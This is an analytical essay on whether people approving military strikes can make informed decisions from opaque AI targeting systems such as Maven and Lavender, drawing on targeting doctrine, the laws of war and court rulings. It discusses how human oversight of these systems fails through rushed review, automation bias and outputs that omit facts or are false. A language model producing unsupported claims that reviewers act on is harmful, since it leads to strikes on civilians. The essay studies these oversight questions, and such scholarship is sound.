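# Can Human Decisions About Lethal Force Be Informed by Opaque Algorithmic Analysis?

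## How computer analysis reaches the person who approves a strike

Armed forces decide what to attack through a process called targeting. Staff gather information about an enemy, identify people, buildings and equipment that might be worth attacking, check each candidate against the law and the commander's aims, and match a weapon to it. Computers have helped with parts of this work for decades, for instance by calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer software proposes the targets. It relies mostly on machine learning, in which a program derives patterns from large numbers of examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The volume of data to be analysed is a large part of its appeal. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reports that US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of video by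 2019, which would take one analyst about two thousand working years to watch.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a person a finding or recommendation, but does not itself carry out the strike. Well-known examples are Maven in the United States and Gospel and Lavender in Israel. The system's output can be a label on an image, a score, a summary or a ranked list. The reviewer is the person who must approve or reject a target that the system has proposed. In practice there are usually several reviewers, such as an analyst, a military lawyer and a commander.

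People disagree about whether a reviewer can make an informed decision about a strike that a computer proposes. Critics argue that the reviewer receives a conclusion without the reasons for it, has little time, and tends to accept what the machine proposes. Defenders reply that commanders have always relied on sources they could not fully check, and that a system with known error rates may be a better source than most. Both sides make claims about what the reviewer receives and when, so it helps to follow one target from the first data to the weapon.

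### From data to a name on a list

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional case of what the military calls a "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, wrote the case to show how such a chain goes wrong. It illustrates the steps well, but it is not evidence of how often real chains fail.

An army is watching a town across the border. Software compares satellite images over time and flags places that have changed. In the past month it has flagged twelve, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army draws an electronic boundary around the building and logs every phone that crosses it. One day a phone enters the area and sends a text message, which the army's software intercepts and translates. The translation contains the words "launching soon", which trigger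 an emergency protocol. The analyst on shift does not speak the local dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

By this point, software has processed satellite images, phone signals and a message, flagged a site, and translated the message into English. The analyst could still disregard both results, but has nothing at hand to show whether the translation is wrong.

Telecoms records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. The army also has a program that scores residents from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to belong to the opposing force. It uses call records, social media connections, posts on open platforms and facial recognition cameras. The program lists anyone who scores at or above a threshold of seven as a member of the opposing force, and Christo's score is seven.

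Some of the people who score above the threshold will be civilians. A false positive occurs when a system wrongly identifies something as a target, such as a civilian it labels a combatant. A false negative is a missed fighter, and moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. As a hypothetical example, suppose the town has 10,000 residents, of whom 500 are fighters. At a threshold of seven, the software lists 400 of the fighters and 190 of the 9,500 civilians. That mislabels only 2% of the civilians, yet about one in three people on the list is a civilian. At a threshold of eight, it might list 300 fighters and 57 civilians. About one in six people on the list is then a civilian, but the army misses 200 fighters instead of 100. Unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly, no threshold removes both errors. Choosing the threshold requires a judgement about which error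 is worse, and someone makes that judgement before any reviewer sees a name.

The list also limits what the reviewer can refuse. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that software that ranks potential targets affects which ones its user sees and concentrates on. A reviewer can remove a name from the list, but will rarely look for a better target that the software ranked two hundredth.

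### From the list to the weapon

In the Airwars story, the rules require an analyst to review the evidence behind a score before confirming or rejecting it. The analyst has three minutes because the protocol treats the threat as imminent. The file contains two Facebook posts that software has classed as possible endorsements of the opposing force. It also shows that about 30% of Christo's Facebook connections and 20% of his Instagram followers belong to that force, that he has called its members six times in two weeks, and that cameras have tracked him near one of its bases three times. The analyst skims the translated posts, skips the rest and confirms the score. Unit command receives a report, signs off quickly and sends a surveillance drone to the community centre. The drone's software labels objects in the video as large boxes or crates and the four people loading them as military-aged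 males, based on their size and gait. The analyst concludes that the cargo is probably connected with recent attacks and urges a strike before the trucks leave.

The translated phrase set off the emergency protocol, which left less time to check the translation and every later step. The report that reaches the commander describes a person scored seven out of ten as an active member of the enemy force.

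A recommendation is supposed to go through further checks before a strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US armed forces' shared manual on targeting, sets out the steps for targets that planners have time to prepare. Other countries' procedures differ in detail.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Where someone can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A possible target and the intelligence about it | A target folder and a place on the candidate list | Staff hold back a candidate whose folder falls short of the standard |
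| Vetting (optional) | Candidates that staff could easily misread, or that may also have civilian uses | Intelligence agencies' comments on risk and uncertainty | Agencies can object, but their comments do not bind the commander |
| Validation | The candidate, the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement | An entry on a target list, with or without restrictions | The validation board turns the candidate down; protected sites belong on a separate no-strike list |
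| Choice of weapon | The target's vulnerabilities and the available weapons | Options, each with an estimate of harm to civilians and their property | Planners drop an option; a high enough estimate sends the case to the defense secretary or the president |
| Commander's decision | A draft list in order of priority and a briefing on the reasons | An approved list, then orders | The commander rejects or changes the list |
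| Execution | Orders and fresh sensor data | Positive identification of the target, then the attack | Commanders cancel or redirect the mission if the situation has changed |

Military lawyers advise the commander and staff on the law and the rules of engagement, but the decision belongs to the commander. The Joint Chiefs also bar commanders from deciding on a strike based on casualty estimates alone.

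Christo's case would instead go through what the manual calls dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The target step includes the validation, the legal check, the damage estimate and the approval. When one aircraft can both find and attack a target, the manual allows a much shorter approval process. On paper, nearly all the points at which someone can refuse remain, but there is less time for each.

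Under the manual, mission planners are supposed to have access to the nominating staff's reasoning about why attacking a target would produce the effect the commander wants, and the Joint Chiefs regard that access as a considerable help. If an analyst picked the target, a planner with doubts can call the analyst. An opaque system is one that its user, and often its maker, cannot trace from input to output. With such a system, the planner may have a score and a log of the evidence behind it, but no account of how much each item counted and nobody to ask. Some decision support is easier to check. The aircraft-range calculation, for example, gives the same answer each time for the same fuel and speed, and anyone can redo it by hand.

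### What the reviewer is looking at

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one military system often fails to apply to another. This matters for strike approval because a reviewer may be checking very different things depending on the system.

Image recognition attaches a label, such as truck, crate or ship, to part of a picture. Developers show a program many images that people have labelled and adjust it until its labels match theirs. Maven began by labelling drone video in this way. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe a Maven map display that can put yellow boxes around potential targets and blue ones around no-strike zones. A reviewer who doubts a label can often look at the same image and judge for themselves, although a blurred object may be as unclear to a person as to the software. Some labels, such as "military-aged male", go beyond what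 the picture shows.

A score for a person concerns whether they belong to an armed group, which a camera cannot record. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, separates a target's physical characteristics (what it is) from its functional ones (what it does), and describes the functional ones as hard to establish because staff mostly cannot observe them directly. Membership is a functional characteristic. According to reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts, Lavender combines patterns of phone calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score, and ranks people by it. Gospel does comparable work on buildings, tunnels and other structures, using drone footage, intercepted communications and data on people's movements. Each of these clues is ambiguous on its own. A man who keeps changing his address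 may be a fighter in hiding, or he may be moving his family away from the bombing. To check the score, the reviewer has to reassess the records behind it, because looking at a picture is not enough.

Large language models, programs that generate text by predicting which words come next, give the reviewer prose or a ranked list. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how this might work. Analysts ask the system for targets in an area. It combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and posts by nearby civilians about troop movements, and returns a ranked list. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks one entry and asks for ways to strike it. When the target is reported to be about to move, the analyst asks again for options,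 limited to aircraft already on station. The system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of harm to civilians. The officers must then weigh the risk that the target escapes against the greater danger to civilians.

A reviewer can open the sources beside each entry, which is an advantage over a bare score. But the model also wrote the sentence that joins those sources into a case for attack, and language models sometimes produce fluent statements that nothing in the data supports. A system poorly trained in local speech can also flag a harmless expression as a threat, as "launching soon" suggests. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note reports that Maven's current interface incorporates Claude, Anthropic's language model, so the same reviewer may get both boxes on a map and a written recommendation from a single product.

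### Where decision support shades into an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. There is no agreed international definition, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the US definitions depend on the human operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. Some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by when they are used and how their mistakes cause harm. Autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, while decision support can be used at every stage from planning to damage assessment. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

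Decision support differs from a supervised autonomous weapon in what happens if the person does nothing. With decision support no strike takes place, whereas a supervised autonomous weapon goes ahead with the attack, because its operator can only interrupt it. The US definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces, counts supervised weapons as autonomous. Some equipment can work either way. The Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself.

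The test does not measure how much the person contributes when they act. If a reviewer confirms every name within seconds, the system is still decision support because a strike needs the confirmation, but a false positive is about as likely to lead to a strike as it would be with no reviewer. Blanchard and Bruun describe this reviewer as a passive approver. How often real reviewers behave this way is an empirical question.

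The label can determine which rules apply, however. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that it leaves out the software that recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, goes further and proposes treating the whole software chain that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive.

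## The argument that approving an opaque output is not an informed decision

Critics of computer-aided targeting seldom set out their argument step by step. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The grounds premise: an informed decision to kill requires grasping the grounds for attacking this target.
2. The opacity premise: an opaque system gives a conclusion without its grounds.
3. The checking premise: the reviewer cannot supply the missing grounds by independent checking.
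4. The conclusion: a reviewer who approves an opaque system's output does not make an informed decision.

The grounds for deciding whether to attack a particular target are the facts about it that make the attack lawful and justified, or not. In the Airwars story, they include whether Christo fights for the opposing force, what the crates contain and who else is near the community centre. His score of seven is at best a sign of some of these facts, and is not itself one of the grounds.

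A reviewer can satisfy the grounds premise without knowing anything about machine learning, provided they know why the army should attack this man, in this building, today. Some critics write as though the reviewer must also understand the software, but *Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that nobody expects a naval officer to understand a Tomahawk missile's guidance algorithm before authorising a launch. That officer, however, has a reason to attack before the missile's software does anything. When software proposes the target, the reviewer hopes to get the reason from the software.

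Knowing that a label is correct is not enough for an informed decision either. Wood and Rebera (2026) note in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that targeting software may correctly identify an enemy combatant and still miss something that counts against attacking him, because developers cannot train a system on every fact that might matter. For example, an image classifier could correctly label a man as a fighter while he is trying to surrender.

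Outputs can be more or less opaque. Christo's file gave the analyst evidence to read, but it did not show whether the score would have dropped below the threshold if one of the posts was a joke. Some products let users ask about their outputs. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the US company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radar, social media and other sources. Palantir claims that users can ask it questions in plain English and get clarification of its outputs. But the answer is itself an output, so the reviewer must also decide whether to trust it.

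The important word in the checking premise is "independent". Software had selected and translated the posts in Christo's file, so an analyst who read every one would still have been checking the software largely against its own output. The software's errors would not have affected independent evidence, such as raw video or a witness on the ground.

Suppose the invented town's list contains 400 fighters and 190 civilians, so about one person in three is a civilian. If the reviewers reject a fifth of the names at random, 320 fighters and 152 civilians remain, and the proportion is the same. If they instead use independent evidence to reject 150 of the civilians and, by mistake, 40 of the fighters, 360 fighters and 40 civilians remain, so one person in ten is a civilian. A high rejection rate therefore does not prove that the review was informed. The reviewers must reject civilians at a higher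 rate than fighters, which requires knowing something about the individuals.

### Why the conclusion needs all three premises

Someone might think that a reviewer only needs to know that a system was right in 95 of the last 100 comparable cases. On that view, an approval can be informed even if the system is opaque and the reviewer cannot check it. If the software gives the grounds for its result, the reviewer does not have to look for them. If the reviewer can find the grounds elsewhere, it matters much less that the software did not provide them.

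Wood and Rebera give an example of that last situation. Security staff use an opaque object-recognition system to flag threats, and it flags somebody who is unarmed. The person reviewing the alert watches the video, sees no weapon and takes no further action. The reviewer may never find out why the system made the mistake, and does not need to. If the video had instead shown a man aiming a rifle at a checkpoint, the reviewer could have approved the use of force because of what they saw, again without knowing why the system flagged him. The software would only have directed their attention to him.

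Wood and Rebera use the example to show what goes wrong when the same recognition system is part of an autonomous weapon and nobody gets the chance to look. The example also shows a limit of the argument about decision support. But it is a favourable case, because the weapon is visible, the video is available and the reviewer has time to watch it. Membership of an armed group is not visible in the same way, so the argument is much stronger against a program such as Lavender than against software that draws a box around a truck.

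Critics often leave out the checking premise. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, argues that opacity prevents operators from understanding how a system produced an output, and therefore from questioning it. But the reviewer in the video example rejected an output without knowing how the system had produced it. The briefing then supplies the missing premise, that users may lack the time or information to make their own judgement, or may not take the time. This repairs the argument but makes part of it an empirical claim, which may hold for some armies or systems and not others.

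### Maoz's munitions store

The cognitive neuroscientist Uri Maoz illustrated the argument with a concrete case in *Why having "humans in the loop" in an AI war is an illusion*, an essay published in MIT Technology Review in April 2026. "Humans in the loop" is the usual phrase for an arrangement in which a system cannot go ahead until a person approves.

In Maoz's example, an AI system proposes an attack on an enemy munitions store and predicts a 92% chance of success. The operator sees a legitimate target and a high chance of success, and approves the attack, but has not been told that it would also damage a hospital. Maoz argues that human oversight fails in such cases because operators cannot know what the system intends before it acts. He calls the difference between what a system calculates and what its overseer can understand an "intention gap", and wants much more research into the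 inner workings of AI systems to close it.

The main problem in this example seems to be that the output left out a relevant fact, not that the software is opaque. If the software were just as opaque but the screen marked every hospital in the blast area, the operator would see the hospital and could refuse the strike without knowing any more about where the 92% came from. If the developers instead left the screen unchanged and published every step of the calculation in a form an expert could follow, an operator with a few minutes to decide would probably not read it and would approve the strike as before.

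The 92% figure adds to the problem because it is only a prediction that the attack will destroy the store. The operator has to decide whether the attack is lawful, and the figure could be perfectly accurate without having any bearing on that.

The example also depends on the checking premise. Under the US procedure for planned targets, the hospital should appear on a no-strike list, and planners should estimate the harm to civilians before the commander decides. The operator would remain ignorant only if the army skipped those checks, or if the checks failed or relied on the same faulty data.

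Maoz could still reply that marking hospitals on the screen works because everyone already knows that hospitals matter. If the software followed readable rules, a tester could go through them and find that damage to civilian buildings was given no weight, or even that it raised the predicted chance of success. With an opaque system, testers have to discover this by trying cases, and they may not try the right one. Opacity therefore makes it harder to learn in advance which facts a system leaves out, and designers won't know to put a fact on the screen if they don't realize the software ignores it. This is a good reason to worry about opaque systems, but it concerns design and testing more than what the operator understands when approving an output.

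The argument does not depend on attributing intentions to the software. *Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a reply to Maoz, objects to doing so, arguing that such software has measurable weaknesses but no hidden aims. A human planner can have hidden aims. An officer who badly wants the store destroyed might leave the hospital out of the briefing, and the commander would be just as uninformed. The difference is that the commander can ask the officer a direct question and punish a false answer.

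### The legal version

Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* makes a legal argument with the same structure. On this account, the laws of war assume that a person who attacks a target can state the facts that led them to believe it was a legitimate military objective. But deep learning systems produce scores and threat classifications without a readable chain of inference. An officer who approves such a result is therefore ratifying a recommendation "whose premises they cannot inspect" and has verified nothing.

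This version requires something other people can observe rather than a state of mind. It is hard to tell whether an officer grasps the grounds for a strike, but a lawyer can ask the officer to state them. "He scored seven" would be a poor answer. A much better one would be "Cameras showed him carrying launch tubes into the building this morning," which the officer could give even if an opaque system had first drawn attention to the man. A rule requiring an answer of the second kind before anyone approves a strike would be fairly easy to write.

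A harder case lies in between. An officer might say, "The system named him, and it is right nine times out of ten." That is also a statement of fact, but it describes the system's record and nothing particular to the man. Armies have long acted on reports from informants they trusted for their track record, so one cannot simply declare that such a statement never counts. Whether it counts depends on the grounds premise, and putting the argument in legal terms does not settle it.

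Responsible Statecraft also raises the concern that courts may be unable to establish the basis for a strike afterwards. This is a real problem, but it is separate from whether the decision was informed. An officer might have excellent reasons for an attack but keep no record of them, so the decision would be informed but hard to review. Another might approve a strike within seconds without anyone reading the computer's complete log, and that uninformed decision would be easy to review.

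The article quickly infers that the officer has no factual basis because the system gives none. To support this, it points to the speed of the strikes. US Central Command said that it had struck more than a thousand targets in Iran within 24 hours, and Responsible Statecraft asserts that people cannot verify targets that fast. The number alone does not show this. If each target took two hours to verify, a thousand would take 2,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 250 people. Staff can also prepare many targets in the weeks before a campaign. Whether the targets could be verified depends on how many reviewers there were, when they began and what information they had, and the article gives no figures for any of these. The law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, which is a lower standard than certainty.

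### A strong claim and a weak claim

People who use this argument may be making either of two claims. The strong claim is that no opaque output can ever inform a decision to use lethal force. The weak claim is that opaque outputs do not inform these decisions in present practice, because reviewers lack the necessary time, evidence or training. Someone who accepts the strong claim should want opaque systems permanently excluded from strike approval, while someone who accepts only the weak claim could allow them once armies changed how reviewers work.

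Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, comes close to the strong claim in a guest post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. She writes that the black-box problem makes it impossible for people to properly understand how these systems reach decisions. She adds that advertised success rates may be deceptive, because some systems keep learning from new data and their error rates shift. An army could deal with the second point by testing a frozen version of the software and using only that one. Wood and Rebera warn, however, that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous one. This difficulty is serious, but it comes from the pace of updates, so it supports the weak claim better than the strong one.

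Human Rights Watch's position is harder to classify. It asks states to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI system until they have met certain conditions, which sounds like the weak claim, but one of those conditions is that all systems be explainable. If nobody can ever adequately explain the outputs of large neural networks, the moratorium on them will never end and the position becomes the strong claim in practice.

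The same briefing lists the forms opacity can take, which helps to separate the two claims. An output may be opaque because the model has no human-readable reasoning, users do not know what data went in, or several components interact in ways that nobody can trace. It may also be opaque because the maker or the army keeps details secret, or because the reviewer lacks documentation, training or time. An army could remove the last group of obstacles without changing the code. Only the obstacles that would remain under the best possible conditions can support the strong claim.

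The strong claim, as worded, is probably false, because the man aiming a rifle at a checkpoint seems to be a counterexample. An opaque output prompts the reviewer to look, and the reviewer then sees the grounds. A defender could narrow the claim to cases in which the reviewer has to rely on the output for a fact they cannot check, such as membership of an armed group. This is much more plausible, but examples of bad approvals could not prove it, since each might have gone differently under a better procedure. Whether the narrower claim is true depends on whether knowing how often a system is right can substitute for knowing the grounds, and on whether explanations of its outputs can reveal them.

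The weak claim, by contrast, is about what armies do, and reports from recent wars bear on it directly. According to the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, whose reporting Human Rights Watch cites, intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender proposed, in many cases only confirming that the target was male. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the outlet's finding that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. If both findings are right, checking only the target's sex was almost useless against the most likely kind of error, because a man wrongly classed as a fighter would always pass. These accounts rest on what officers told reporters, so they are better evidence that such reviews happened than of how common they were.

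Keating also describes a case in which someone caught the mistake. CNN reported in September 2026 that, during the war with Iran, US forces had been preparing to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to produce the report, which was entirely false, and military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the error. CNN's account does not make clear how the analyst used the software or how the error was found. The case shows that a false finding can pass through much of a military organisation and that people can still stop it. It fits the weak claim, but it is only indirect evidence about strikes because the planned operation was a boarding.

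The US strike on an elementary school in Minab, on the first day of the war with Iran, gives more direct evidence. A preliminary military investigation attributed it to outdated intelligence. Maven's role is still in question, but the reply to Maoz observes that publicly available satellite images would have shown a sports field beside the building. If so, a reviewer could have obtained independent evidence, and the people who approved the strike either did not look for it or did not act on it. That is enough for the weak claim that reviewers do not check, but it counts against the strong claim that they cannot.

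In *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, Küsters and Conradie reach a similar view of present practice. They see the main failure as one of oversight, not technology, because a person formally approves each decision but incentives, political pressure and the opacity of the systems undermine that approval. On their account, removing the opacity would leave the other causes in place.

### Which premise opponents reject

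The reply to Maoz rejects the grounds premise, as do opponents who think a tested system with published error rates can inform a decision. People who judge a decision by its accuracy in effect reject it too. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) summarises, in order to dispute it, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's argument that autonomous weapons would target more accurately because they would avoid human biases and negative emotions. Researchers who work on explainable AI, meaning methods that produce a human-readable account of why a system gave an output, hope to make the opacity premise false. Military writers more often reject the checking premise. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* replies that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide, but this describes the procedure,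 not how thoroughly anyone follows it. An experiment reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives this group some support. It found no evidence that people approving strikes showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag. Other opponents accept that reviewers are often badly informed but deny that software is the reason. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the school strike with two US attacks in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that killed patients and staff at a medical facility and one in 2021 that killed a group of civilians whom US forces had misidentified.

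## What an informed decision to use lethal force requires

The grounds premise requires the person deciding to grasp the grounds for attacking this target, but it does not settle how much that person has to know. A reviewer might have four levels of information about a proposed target:

1. The output itself.
2. How often such outputs are right in similar conditions.
3. The evidence about this target.
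4. How the system got from that evidence to the output.

In Christo's case, level 1 is the score of seven. Level 2 would be a finding, from army tests of the program in similar towns, that about two in three of the people it listed were fighters. Level 3 includes his phone calls, the camera sightings near the base, the contents of the crates and who else is at the community centre. Level 4 would be how much weight the program gave each call, and whether he would have stayed above the threshold without the two Facebook posts.

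A higher level is not always more useful. An engineer might be able to recompute the score by hand and still not know whether people who score seven tend to be fighters. An analyst could read Christo's whole file without knowing the program's error rate.

Much of the argument about opaque systems depends on which level the premise requires. If it requires only level 2, a good test record is sufficient. If it requires level 3, the reviewer has to find evidence about the individual case. If it requires level 4, no reviewer can make an informed decision based on an opaque system, whatever else they know.

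### What the law requires attackers to find out

The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57(2)(a) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. Under Article 52(2), a building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) gives the example of a house that once held weapons, where an attacker has to ask whether it still does or whether the enemy will use it that way again.

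These questions are about one house on one day, so the verification rule points to level 3. But the rule requires only feasible efforts to verify, so an attacker who has no feasible way of getting more evidence does not break it by lacking that evidence. Other rules may still forbid the attack.

Evidence about a target may also fail to show that it is military. On 21 September 2015, coalition aircraft destroyed the homes of the Razzo family in Mosul, Iraq, and killed four people. The law professor Adil Haque discusses the coalition's partly redacted report in Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*. Intelligence reports had indicated that the Islamic State group was using a building next door. A drone then filmed the homes for 95 minutes over three days and recorded unarmed men opening a gate for vehicles. The coalition interpreted this as "access control" and did not find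 the absence of weapons unusual, since the group tended to hide them. Haque objects that unarmed men opening a gate are equally consistent with a civilian home, and that the verification rule requires attackers to look for evidence that distinguishes a military target from a civilian one.

Probability theory gives the same result. A new observation multiplies the odds that a target is military by the ratio of how often the observation would occur at a military site to how often it would occur at a civilian one. Suppose analysts initially think a house is equally likely to be a base or a home. If men open gates at 90% of bases and 90% of homes, the ratio is one and the chance that the house is a base stays at 50%, however long the drone watches. If men carry rifles into half of all bases but only 5% of homes, seeing that once raises the chance to about 91%. A thick file can therefore contain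 very little level 3 information. Haque says he cannot be certain the strike was illegal, because parts of the report remain secret, but he finds nothing in it to suggest that further surveillance was infeasible.

Even good evidence usually leaves some doubt. Under Article 50(1), attackers must treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt", and Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilians. The treaty does not define how much doubt triggers these presumptions. Its negotiators debated the wording but did not settle the question, and lawyers have disagreed about it since.

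| Position | Doubt that rules out an attack |
|---|---|
| Netherlands, Spain, Special Court for Sierra Leone | Any doubt |
| United Kingdom, France | Substantial doubt, but the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | Depends on the target's likely military value and the harm a mistake would do |
| Expert manual on air and missile warfare | As much as would make a reasonable attacker hold back |
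| US Law of War Manual, 2015 | No presumption of civilian status; commanders decide in good faith, but not on speculation |

The Pentagon revised its manual in 2023 to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Schmitt and Schauss reject the strictest reading of the treaty because states have long attacked targets despite some doubt. They want attackers to judge doubt in context, and describe a proposal by the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn that requires more evidence for some targets than for others. Reasonable suspicion would be enough against soldiers and military equipment in a conventional war. Attacking a civilian for taking part in the fighting would require evidence that made it more likely than not that he was doing so.

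In the invented town, about 68% of the people on the list are fighters when the threshold is seven, and 84% when it is eight. Someone who asks only whether a listed person is more likely than not a fighter could accept both lists, but a commander who follows the Dutch rule could accept neither. The doubt rule, however, concerns the amount of doubt, not the kind of evidence, so on its own it would let a reviewer rely on level 2 information if the error rate were low enough. The verification rule obliges an attacker to go and look at the individual, if feasible.

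The rule of proportionality in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a) also forbids attacks when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". To apply it, a reviewer needs to know what the attack would achieve and who is likely to be nearby. Christo's score would provide neither, even if it were certain to be right about him. So a reviewer who could rely on level 2 information for a person's status would still need level 3 information about the attack.

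Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, worries that software will reduce this judgement to a calculation. Some armed forces already set a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may need no higher approval. Dorsey argues that a fixed number cannot replace a case-by-case assessment, because the same number of deaths may be excessive for one target and not for another. A casualty estimate can still help someone who goes on to weigh it. But the weighing is not information, so it does not belong to any of the four levels, and a reviewer could know everything about a target and still make this judgement badly.

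### Judging commanders on what they knew

The law judges a commander's decision by the situation as it appeared at the time, even if the commander turns out to be wrong. In late 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic was retreating from Finland through the Norwegian province of Finnmark. He expected Soviet troops to follow, so he removed most of the population and destroyed the housing, roads and ports. The Soviet advance was smaller than he expected. In the Hostages case, a US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charge of wanton destruction in 1948. The judges were "obliged to judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time", according to the judgment reproduced in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949). Extreme cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible, and he could honestly conclude that the destruction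 was necessary. Swedish Defence University's *Honest Errors* (2021) calls this standard the "Rendulic Rule" and describes it as a key principle of customary law.

The same tribunal also held that a general in charge of occupied territory must ask for more when the reports he receives are plainly inadequate, and that he cannot use his own failure to ask as a defence. Without that duty, a commander might do best to know as little as possible. The ruling concerned generals who claimed not to know about unlawful killings in areas they controlled, not targeting, but it is still a reasonable guide. Rendulic could hardly have obtained the information he lacked, whereas a commander who receives a report that someone "scored seven", and has an hour to spare, can ask to see the file.

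A later court used a more objective test. In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, over the shelling and sniping of civilians there. According to the court's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the test of proportionality is whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The judges found one shelling disproportionate although half of the victims were soldiers, because when it was planned it was clearly expected to cause excessive harm to civilians. They also held that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable, given the circumstances and information, to believe that the person is a combatant.

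Lawyers often combine these rulings into the standard of the "reasonable commander", who acts as a competent officer would in the same situation. The Galić test covers the information available to the attacker, even if the attacker did not read it, which would include the parts of Christo's file that the analyst skipped. In the analyst's defence, the circumstances included the three-minute limit. But the designers of the emergency protocol chose that limit, and Article 57 covers those who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them.

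A failure to verify is not automatically a war crime. To convict someone of attacking civilians, the Galić judges required proof that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. They held that recklessness was enough for a conviction but mere negligence was not. A reviewer can therefore fall short of what the treaty requires without committing a crime, so an acquittal is weak evidence that a decision was informed.

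The reasonable-commander standard also gives level 2 a role. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard. They add that a commander must disregard a system whose outputs keep proving wrong, which is possible only if somebody keeps track of its errors. This seems right for any source, because an officer who acts on a report with no idea whether its author is usually right is not using it reasonably.

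No rule in the treaty mentions level 4. Trabucco and Larsen nevertheless worry that a commander who cannot trace an output cannot confirm that the system worked as intended. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Greipl argues that the law assumes a rational decision-maker who stays sufficiently aware of what the technology produces. She considers this assumption idealised because software also affects how its users see a situation, often without their noticing. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that such systems can displace people from legally significant decisions. These are reasons to doubt that reviewers will meet their duties with an opaque system, but they do not show that the law requires a reviewer to follow the system's calculations.

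### Whether the decider must also understand why

A lawful killing may still be wrong, so the legal rules do not settle the grounds premise. Philosophers call a person "liable to attack" if attacking them would not wrong them, for example because of a threat they pose. One view is that a person who kills needs only a justified belief that the target is liable. Another is that the killer must also understand why the target is liable.

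In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) opposes what he calls the Balancing Approach, on which the certainty a soldier needs before using lethal force rises and falls with the military and humanitarian stakes. Suppose a soldier thinks there is a 30% chance that an approaching man is a bomber who will kill ten people, and a 70% chance that he is a harmless civilian. On average, shooting him would save three lives and kill 0.7 civilians, so a soldier who only balanced those numbers would shoot.

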